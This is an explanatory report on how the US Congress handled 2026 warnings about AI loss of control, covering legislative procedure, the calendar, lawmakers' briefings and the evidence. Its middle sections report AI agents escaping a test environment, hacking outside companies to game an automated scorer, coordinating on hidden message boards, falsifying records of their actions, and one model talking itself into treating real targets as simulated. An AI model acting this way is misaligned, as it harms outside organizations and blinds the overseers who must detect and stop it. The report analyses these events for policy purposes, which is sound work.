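# How the US Congress responded to warnings of AI loss of control before the 2026 midterm elections

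## The situation in September 2026 and how a bill becomes law

On Monday, September 14, 2026, the US House and Senate were both in Washington for the first time since July 23, according to ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026). They returned to urgent warnings that humans could lose control of artificial intelligence. In the preceding week, a researcher who had just quit the industry had accused two leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and the chief executive of one of them, Anthropic, had urged AI companies to slow down. The House had only four legislative days (days on which it meets to do business) left before its members went home to campaign for the November 3 election, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

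Republicans held the presidency, under Donald Trump, and the majority in both chambers of Congress. Mike Johnson of Louisiana, the Speaker of the House, largely decided which bills came to a vote there and on which days the House sat. John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, chose what the Senate took up, but he had less control because Senate rules give the minority far more power to delay. Hakeem Jeffries led the Democrats in the House and Chuck Schumer led them in the Senate, both representing New York. Jeffries could do little more than object to Johnson's decisions, while Schumer could stop most bills if 41 senators stood with him.

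The midterm election fell halfway through the president's four-year term, with every House seat and about a third of Senate seats at stake. Any action Congress took on AI in September would come while campaigns were under way.

### The terms of the argument

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence, such as the model behind the newest paid version of ChatGPT. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are *frontier developers*. People use the term loosely in conversation, but a statute has to define it exactly because the definition determines which companies must comply. Each bill defines it differently.

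*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an office might give an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, the passwords to the office's email and bank accounts. If a manager told the agent to stop and it kept running from a copy it had made on another computer, that would be loss of control. A chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund policy is a different problem, because someone can still switch it off.

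*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. A pocket calculator is better than any accountant at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas a superintelligent system would also be better at tax law and at running the firm.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. On June 4, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Research also involves choosing experiments and judging results, and the 80% figure does not show whether people or AI systems do that work.

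The last term, *preemption*, means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For example, a cereal maker prints one nutrition label for all 50 states because federal law sets the label and bars states from requiring a different one. A federal AI law could override the AI laws that states have passed or leave them in force.

### From introduction to signature

A bill begins when a member of Congress introduces it. This is easy, and members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year House term, which is also called a Congress.

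The bill then goes to a committee, a smaller group of members who handle a particular subject, and most bills end there. The committee's chair decides which bills receive a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reported in July that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was aiming to hold a markup of AI bills on July 29 but had scheduled nothing. A Republican privacy bill was also stuck in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with no timetable. AI fits this system poorly because it touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Several committees therefore have a claim on it, and eNCA observed that they rarely move together.

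The Speaker and the majority's leadership control whether a bill that leaves a House committee reaches the floor. Ordinarily the Rules Committee sets the length of debate and the amendments that members may offer, and the bill then needs a simple majority to pass. Measures with wide support can take a faster route, *suspension of the rules*, which limits debate to 40 minutes and forbids floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Members can also force a bill out of committee against the Speaker's wishes if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but the required waiting periods make that route poorly suited to a week with four working days.

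The Senate is slower by design because its members can hold up most bills by extended debate, the *filibuster*, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, a step called *cloture*. Republicans had fewer than 60 seats. A simple majority can end debate on nominations. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery logged one cloture vote of 53 to 46 on a judge for the Middle District of Florida, which was enough for a nomination but would have been seven votes short for a bill. A simple majority can also pass tax and spending measures under a procedure called budget reconciliation, but the Senate's rules keep most regulation out of such measures, so the procedure was of little use for imposing safety rules on AI companies.

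Cloture also takes time, even when a bill's supporters have the votes. The leader files a motion, a full day passes, senators vote, and opponents may then claim up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can require this process on the *motion to proceed*, which decides whether the Senate takes up the bill at all, then on a major amendment, and again on the bill itself. The Protect College Sports Act went through cloture at all three stages in September 2026. Senate Democrats' *Senate Schedule* shows senators debating the motion to proceed on September 16, a substitute amendment on September 23 and 24, and the amended bill on September 28, with no business on several days in between. The bill took up a large part of the Senate's last weeks before the election, even though Cruz had written the substitute text with a Democrat, Maria Cantwell.

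Senators can skip nearly all of this by *unanimous consent*, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless even one senator objects. It therefore works for bills that no senator strongly opposes, and a bill regulating how some of the country's largest companies run their research was unlikely to pass this way.

Both chambers must then pass the same text. A large majority in one chamber does not guarantee passage in the other. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package containing the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on internet platforms, but the House did not pass the measure, as Duball recounts. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's main supporters, was still trying to pass it in July 2026.

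Finally the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. A two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. If the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return. In that case the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. Sponsors of an AI bill in 2026 therefore had to win over either Trump or two-thirds of each chamber, and a bill passed in the last days of December risked a pocket veto.

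A Congress ends at noon on January 3 of each odd-numbered year, unless Congress sets a different day by law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 119th Congress, elected in 2024, was due to end on January 3, 2027, and any bill still unfinished then would lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. A party that expects to gain seats in an election may therefore prefer to wait and start again in January with more votes.

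Four days was too short to pass a disputed bill but ample for an agreed one, as Congress had just shown. In early August the Senate took up a stopgap bill to keep the government funded. *Catch Them While You Can* (Silverio 2026) reported that, after the Senate passed it, House leaders planned to take it up under suspension of the rules. The House came back on Monday, August 31, and Trump signed the bill on Wednesday, September 2. But leaders of both parties wanted that bill, and its text was finished before the House returned. On September 14 the bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic AI risk had no published text. The House had AI bills with text, including one to require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but none was close to passing.

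### The calendar, planned and actual

The House and Senate both returned on November 9, after the election. Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025) had reported that date from the House calendar, and PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) covered the House's return that day. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) correctly reported that the House would be in recess "through early November", while Shutt's *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (2026) incorrectly said both chambers would be away until mid-November.

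The departure dates changed more than the return dates. The House was originally scheduled to sit until October 1, but on September 3 its Republican leaders cancelled the last two weeks, leaving four days in session (Roll Call, *House plans quick September exit*, 2026). Members left a day early, on Wednesday, September 16, so the House sat for only three days (Shutt, *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*, 2026). The Senate adjourned two weeks later, on September 30 (Goddard, *Senate Leaves Town Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Through October it held only *pro forma* sessions, brief meetings at which senators do no business.

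| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Return after the summer | August 31 for one week, then September 14 | September 14 |
| Planned last day before the election | October 1, later September 17 | October 2 |
| Actual last day before the election | September 16 | September 30 |
| Return after the election | November 9 | November 9 |
| Planned last day of the year | December 17 | December 18 |

The House was away for nearly eight weeks and the Senate for nearly six. *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (Roll Call, 2025) lists the planned end dates, which could still change.

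The *lame-duck session* is the period between an election and the new Congress, when members who have lost or are retiring still vote. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, but Republicans kept both chambers for the remaining five working weeks, according to News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026). The House had 20 voting days scheduled in those weeks, and an AI bill would have had to compete for them. Stopgap funding was due to run out on December 11, and Political Wire's *Congress Returns to a Reordered Washington* (2026), quoting the New York Times, listed defense and farm legislation, many nominations and an effort to impeach the defense secretary among the other business.

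Before senators returned, Thune had already given the first slot to a bill to speed up permits for infrastructure projects. He had filed for cloture, with the vote set for the evening of November 9. The bill used the number of an unrelated House tax measure, H.R.2347. Senators often use a House bill as a *legislative vehicle*, replacing its text with their own. They could have done the same for an AI bill if they had a text ready and a leader willing to give it days of floor time.

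### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **July 21:** OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies.
- **July 28:** AI company employees, 1,134 of them at first, publish a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported.
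- **Early August:** The Trump administration introduces a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.
- **September 8:** Jacob Coxon, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, quits the industry in protest.
- **September 12:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agree within hours.
- **September 14:** Both chambers of Congress are back in Washington.
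- **September 16:** The House leaves to campaign.
- **September 29:** Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary agreement, the White House accord.
- **September 30:** The Senate leaves to campaign.
- **November 3:** Democrats win majorities in both chambers, which they take up in January.
- **November 9:** The old Congress returns for the lame-duck session.
- **By early December:** Members of Congress have put forward stronger AI bills than those of September.

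## Judging the warnings: what lawmakers were told and how strong it was

By the time the House returned on September 14, its members had heard three claims about AI, often presented as one. The first was that AI models had already got around limits that their developers set in tests. The second was that people could lose control of AI systems within a few years. The third and most serious was that AI could kill everyone, perhaps by the end of the decade. Lawmakers had good reason to judge each claim separately, because company records and outside investigators supported the first, while the other two rested mostly on the judgment of people who build the systems.

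### The July incidents

On July 16 Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not realize that it was responsible until July 20, and it announced this the next day.

In OpenAI's (2026) first account, several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, were taking an internal hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test in an environment closed off from the internet and had reduced the safeguards that make its models refuse such work, so that it could measure their full ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

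Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require an off switch for AI. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) linked the bill to the escape of two AI models, but OpenAI had released only preliminary findings. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the episode.

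The details released on August 26 were worse. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started in May, while the research model was still in training. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents, many copies of a model each working on its own task, apart from one another, but they found a way to leave notes in a shared system, which became a message board. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of that system in early July did not know the board existed. They rebuilt the system, unknowingly wiping the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had made another board.

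An outside investigation published the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that the public had until then thought one or two agents were involved.

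The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it. In July OpenAI had described the models as looking for answers, but many agents were stuck on tasks they believed to be impossible and had soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got those answers, and the attack did not improve their scores.

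Two findings in this record matter most for judging the danger. First, over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined it, even though some agents noted in their written reasoning that they were going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside the intended scope of its task. Second, some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale successes in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and showed no sign of trying to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but anyone who later relied on those records would still have been misled.

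This account is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of how well OpenAI handled them, which the investigators did not examine. The three investigators took no payment and saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at a single week, and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

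OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its model Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

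The resemblance to OpenAI's case is only partial. Claude did not break out of anything. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left the connection open. Claude therefore took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. What the three versions of Claude did when signs of the truth appeared is more telling:

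- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Its code ran on 15 outside systems.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That is, it put most of the blame on how people had set up the tests and less on the model's *alignment*, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers intend. Its later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described a security failure but added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. SecurityWeek also reported a fourth incident, from January,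 which the first review had missed because it overlooked a batch of transcripts. On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setup could not be the whole explanation.

By September, models had evaded limits in tests at OpenAI, and Claude had overstepped in a different way at Anthropic. This was not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still shut the systems down. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its servers, and OpenAI halted the test runs and deactivated the research model. But OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, eleven days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. Being able to shut a system down gives no protection until someone knows there is a reason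 to do it.

A serious argument for discounting the incidents is that both companies had deliberately removed safeguards that protect their public products. Anthropic stated that those safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The argument holds for products that a careful company runs on its own computers, but it is weaker for models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

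### The employees' letter

Frontier lab employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They believed that their companies were close to automating AI research, and they saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a request the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

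The request was cautious. The signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development if necessary but, as The Decoder observed, did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted government help because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, writing that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

The letter's strength as evidence comes from who signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei signed, along with staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that the total passed 1,200 within a day. Many signatories work with models and results that outsiders never see, but this also meant that outsiders could not check their judgment. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatories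 and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter were anonymous. The signatories also disagreed about many other things. A lawmaker could fairly conclude that concern about losing control was common inside the leading companies, but the letter gave no date by which a loss of control might happen and no estimate of how likely it was.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon was far blunter. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, on *pretraining*, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in the text Harici reproduced. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

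Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him up. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger's reply, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and a post by Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

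The line about hacking anything is a prediction, while the lines about what developers believe are testimony from three men who were well placed to know. Hubinger and Marks were describing their own field while still working in it, so Congress could take it as established that some of the people building these systems thought extinction possible, though the sincerity of that belief does not establish whether it was correct.

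The three researchers also wrote that extinction "could" happen, and they did not call it more likely than not in any of the lines that spread widely. That distinction was easy to miss in a week of headlines about the end of humanity, and a lawmaker who heard "AI will probably kill us" heard a stronger claim than the researchers had written. Rejecting that claim does not answer the weaker one, because even possible extinction would be an extraordinary thing for an industry to accept.

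Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had been saying much the same thing for some time. But Congress had not seen such a message reach so large an audience, with more than 115 million views by the next day, or seen current employees publicly agree with a colleague who had just denounced their employer. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead also conceded that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. This admission deserved more attention than it got, because it described the current situation and came from someone whose job is to find the solution. Congress could have followed it up with questions.

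### Amodei's essay

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei gave the most specific forecast of the summer in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a large group of agents could do when its aims went wrong.

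Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm could grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. This forecast of loss of control describes an economic disaster, not extinction.

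The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that abilities will grow while alignment stays as bad as it was in July. Anthropic, Amodei's own company, had some evidence against this, since the newest of its three models was the one that stopped. But it warned against reading much into this, because three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The forecast also depends on whether defenders improve as fast as attackers, and Hugging Face had caught the intruders with the help of its own AI agents. Amodei called the 6-to-12-month figure a worry, which is a fair description of an informed guess by someone who could see how fast the unreleased models were improving.

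He was firmer about what to do. Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong. Current models could teach them a great deal, and he believed that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
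2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Amodei added that none of this meant halting the training of new models. Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Competitors rarely agree that their industry is moving too fast, and for Congress their agreement weakened the objection that only outsiders and disgruntled staff were worried. But it adds little evidence about the risk itself. Musk's three-word post, for example, gave no reasons and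 did not commit him to anything.

### From a failed test to a catastrophe

The July incidents are direct evidence for the claim about tests. They are evidence for the claim about losing control only if we also assume that abilities keep growing quickly, that alignment and monitoring fail to keep up, and that somebody runs such a system without adequate safeguards. The letter and Amodei's essay are informed opinion that these assumptions may hold. No one had tested the assumptions together, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so safely.

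For a system beyond human control to cause human extinction, it would also have to be capable of killing everyone and act in ways that led to that result. The July records contain no evidence for or against the first condition. On the second, they describe agents that damaged other people's property while trying to pass a test. This is poor evidence of hostility to humans, but better evidence of a problem that worries many AI safety researchers more, in which a system pursues a narrow goal and doesn't stop when it detects that it is causing harm.

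Amodei rejected the image of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November essay in which he set out a plan for legislation, he argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If he is right, no one can say whether extinction is "likely" without first saying what companies and governments, including Congress, will do.

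Lawmakers could support modest measures without settling any of this. The incidents alone were reason enough to ask whether developers should have to report such events and let outsiders examine them, given how much OpenAI's first account had left out. A pause in development would have far greater drawbacks, and the case for one depended much more on forecasts.

### The doubters

Critics doubted the warnings for several reasons, and Dave Karpf questioned the motive behind them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was then leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Rules requiring every company to adopt Anthropic's existing testing and auditing practices would cost its rivals more than they would cost Anthropic.

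Karpf was just as skeptical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would either be paid by people invested in its success or earn a fraction of what the staff around them earned. Karpf expected the lower-paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

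These are good objections to letting the industry write its own rules, but they don't count against the claim that the danger is real, and Karpf did not present them as if they did. He thought that Amodei's concern was genuine and that the race between companies was "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Amodei acknowledged that his support for regulation had long drawn accusations of hype and *regulatory capture*, which means bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

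The charge of self-interest does not fit Coxon well. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This answers the accusation about money, but it does not show that his forecast is right. The charge does not fit the July incidents well either. A company might gain from a reputation for powerful models, but OpenAI did not invent these events. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had come forward, and the outside investigators found a larger and stranger attack than OpenAI had first described.

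Republican leaders mostly doubted the need to hurry. Speaker Johnson told CNN on September 13 that lawmakers should not panic, and eNCA quoted his warning that an "emergency session" to regulate AI would lose the race to China. This argument about the harm of acting could be correct even if Coxon were right about everything, and it does not address the evidence from July. President Trump went further and dismissed the concerns as exaggerated.

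The most direct rejection came from the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," referring to Coxon. The lawmaker added that people who arrived with such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. Judging warnings by how alarming they sound is a sensible rule of thumb for busy people, since most predictions of doom have failed, but it would have led lawmakers to dismiss the well-documented events of July along with the forecasts. The same lawmaker admitted that Capitol Hill needed "a better handle" on AI.

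## Getting the facts: classified briefings, outside experts and a possible AI committee

Members of Congress who wanted to understand AI better had to rely on people who had seen the evidence: company staff, administration officials and a few outsiders to whom a company had given access. Legislators could not examine the models themselves, because a frontier model runs on its developer's computers. The developer also holds the most important records, such as the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face.

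### What developers disclosed and what Congress could ask

The developers knew the most, and they chose what to release. OpenAI's account of August 26 was much fuller than its first one, but nine days later Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling the public (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The following week, six research groups said the agents had passed messages through at least ten more undisclosed sites (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A senator who had read OpenAI's August report would still not have known how widely its agents had been operating.

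Any member of Congress can write to a company to ask for more information. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called OpenAI's test and its reported failure to contain the attack "reckless" and wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details" of this and similar incidents. A company can ignore a letter from one senator, but a committee can compel documents and sworn testimony with a subpoena. A subpoena generally requires the support of the committee's chair or a majority of its members, so in September 2026 the decision was up to Republicans.

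Congress held many hearings on AI, including four in a single week of September 2025, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). At one, a House Judiciary subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Republicans' witnesses came from two think tanks and a university. Such witnesses can help members compare legal options, but they are unlikely to know what happened inside a company's test environment.

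Former officials are limited in a different way, because their knowledge goes out of date. In July 2026, several told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony was useful on the theft of AI models, but it did little to show whether a developer could control a model that had not been stolen, the question OpenAI's disclosure raised the same week.

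### Schumer's demand for a classified briefing

On September 14, the day the Senate returned, Chuck Schumer called on senior Trump administration officials to give all senators a classified briefing on AI. He did not name the officials or propose a date. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report on the New York news site FingerLakes1.com, lists the three subjects in his statement.

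The first was how the administration tested frontier models before their release. Schumer wanted officials to explain how they assessed potentially severe risks and what safeguards were in place, and he complained that the administration had not made its testing framework public. The administration had announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the government would be reviewing, had already reviewed a draft and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

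Schumer also asked what the administration was doing to keep advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and other critical US technology from supporting China's technological and military development. He did not propose a specific new export restriction.

The third was AI-assisted cyberattacks. Schumer asked how the government would protect hospitals, schools, water and power supplies, phone and internet networks, and election systems. He had already written to Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, on May 7 to ask how the department would help state and local governments prepare for hacking by frontier models, as MeriTalk reported. By then the department had suspended funding for a center those governments used to share information about cyber threats.

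Only the first subject was directly relevant to loss of control. Senators could have received complete answers about chips and hospitals without learning anything about whether OpenAI or Anthropic could keep agents inside a test. Even on the first subject, officials could pass on only what they had learned from their own tests or from the companies. Schumer cited industry leaders' warnings as his reason for requesting the briefing, but he asked mainly about the government's own preparations.

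Officials can tell senators things in a classified briefing that they cannot say at a public hearing, so classification would have removed their easiest excuse for vague answers. For example, what the government knows about Chinese chip purchases may come from spies or intercepted messages, and a frank list of weaknesses in hospital networks would help anyone planning to attack them.

The drawback is that senators cannot repeat what they hear in a classified briefing. A senator alarmed by the briefing could not have cited the reason in a floor speech, shown it to a doubtful colleague's uncleared staff or asked an independent researcher to check it. Five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August had tried to get around this by asking for an unclassified reply "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk. That was probably the better request for anyone who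 hoped to pass a law, since a public argument needs some facts that the public can see.

Schumer also said Congress might have to act if the administration did not, and called for "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public". He did not announce a bill at the same time.

There is no public record that the briefing took place. A secret briefing can leave a public record, as one did in 2023, when Schumer was majority leader and a Democrat was president. That summer, he and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, arranged three AI briefings for all senators. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, he described the first as covering the state of the technology, the second as a classified presentation on national security and the third as a look at where AI was heading. About 70 senators came to the classified session on July 11.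 The speakers included the deputy defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the next day Schumer publicly called the session a "candid, wake up call", as Defense Daily reported in *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

A similar event in September 2026 would probably have drawn some public comment, although the lack of comment does not prove that officials told senators nothing in private. Schumer was in a much weaker position than in 2023. The officials he wanted to question worked for a president who dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and as minority leader he could not order them to appear.

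Schumer kept pressing the China question in public. In a floor speech that week, he urged Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips before Trump's planned meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026). On September 23 he held a news conference about the meeting with two other Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Chip sales were an easier subject to pursue, because a senator can oppose them without being briefed on a secret testing framework.

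### Sanders's private briefing

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, did not need the administration's cooperation, because he invited people from outside government. "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue," he wrote to fellow senators, in a letter that Axios obtained. He invited senators of both parties to a private session on September 16, from four to five in the afternoon, with three speakers:

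- Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and 2024 Nobel laureate, whose work helped make modern AI possible. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for greater caution in developing AI.
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face.

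The session went ahead, but neither Sanders nor the speakers appear to have said publicly which senators attended or what they asked. As he left, Hinton warned that perhaps one year remained to set limits on AI (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, HuffPost Greece). Tegmark told Fox News Digital that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The FDA, the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

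Senators should have treated Hinton's forecast of a year, like Amodei's of 6 to 12 months, as an informed guess worth taking seriously. Unlike Hinton and Tegmark, Cotra had read OpenAI's transcripts on its premises, so a senator could have asked her what the agents wrote before they attacked and how many of them held back. She was a less useful witness on whether OpenAI had acted responsibly, since her team had not examined that.

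Stan noted that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. In 2023, by contrast, Schumer followed his briefings with nine forums on AI, and the guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and he said afterwards that "every single person raised their hand" (Fortune, 2024). Their agreement committed the executives to little, because the question did not specify any rule they would have to follow.

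Leaving the companies out spared senators a sales pitch, but it also meant they could not ask OpenAI why it had missed its agents' message board for so long. Sanders was also behind legislation to pause AI development, and a skeptical Republican might reasonably have expected the panel to support it. Including a researcher who thought the danger overstated would have made the briefing more useful to undecided senators. An hour was also very little time for three experts and a room full of senators, and a private briefing produces no sworn testimony for others to check later.

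### Chatbots in congressional offices

Many congressional offices were already using AI every day. The Senate had approved ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for official work. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* cited the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing Congress, as saying that House aides could use those three and Anthropic's Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) found that lawmakers and aides used chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' mail, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. An aide could therefore use ChatGPT to draft questions for the head of OpenAI, the company that makes it.

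It is hard to judge how carefully offices did this. FedScoop reported that the Senate's notice to staff referred them to its AI policy, which is not public, and that it was unclear how individual offices treated the tools. Committee aides who handled classified material worked under strict protocols.

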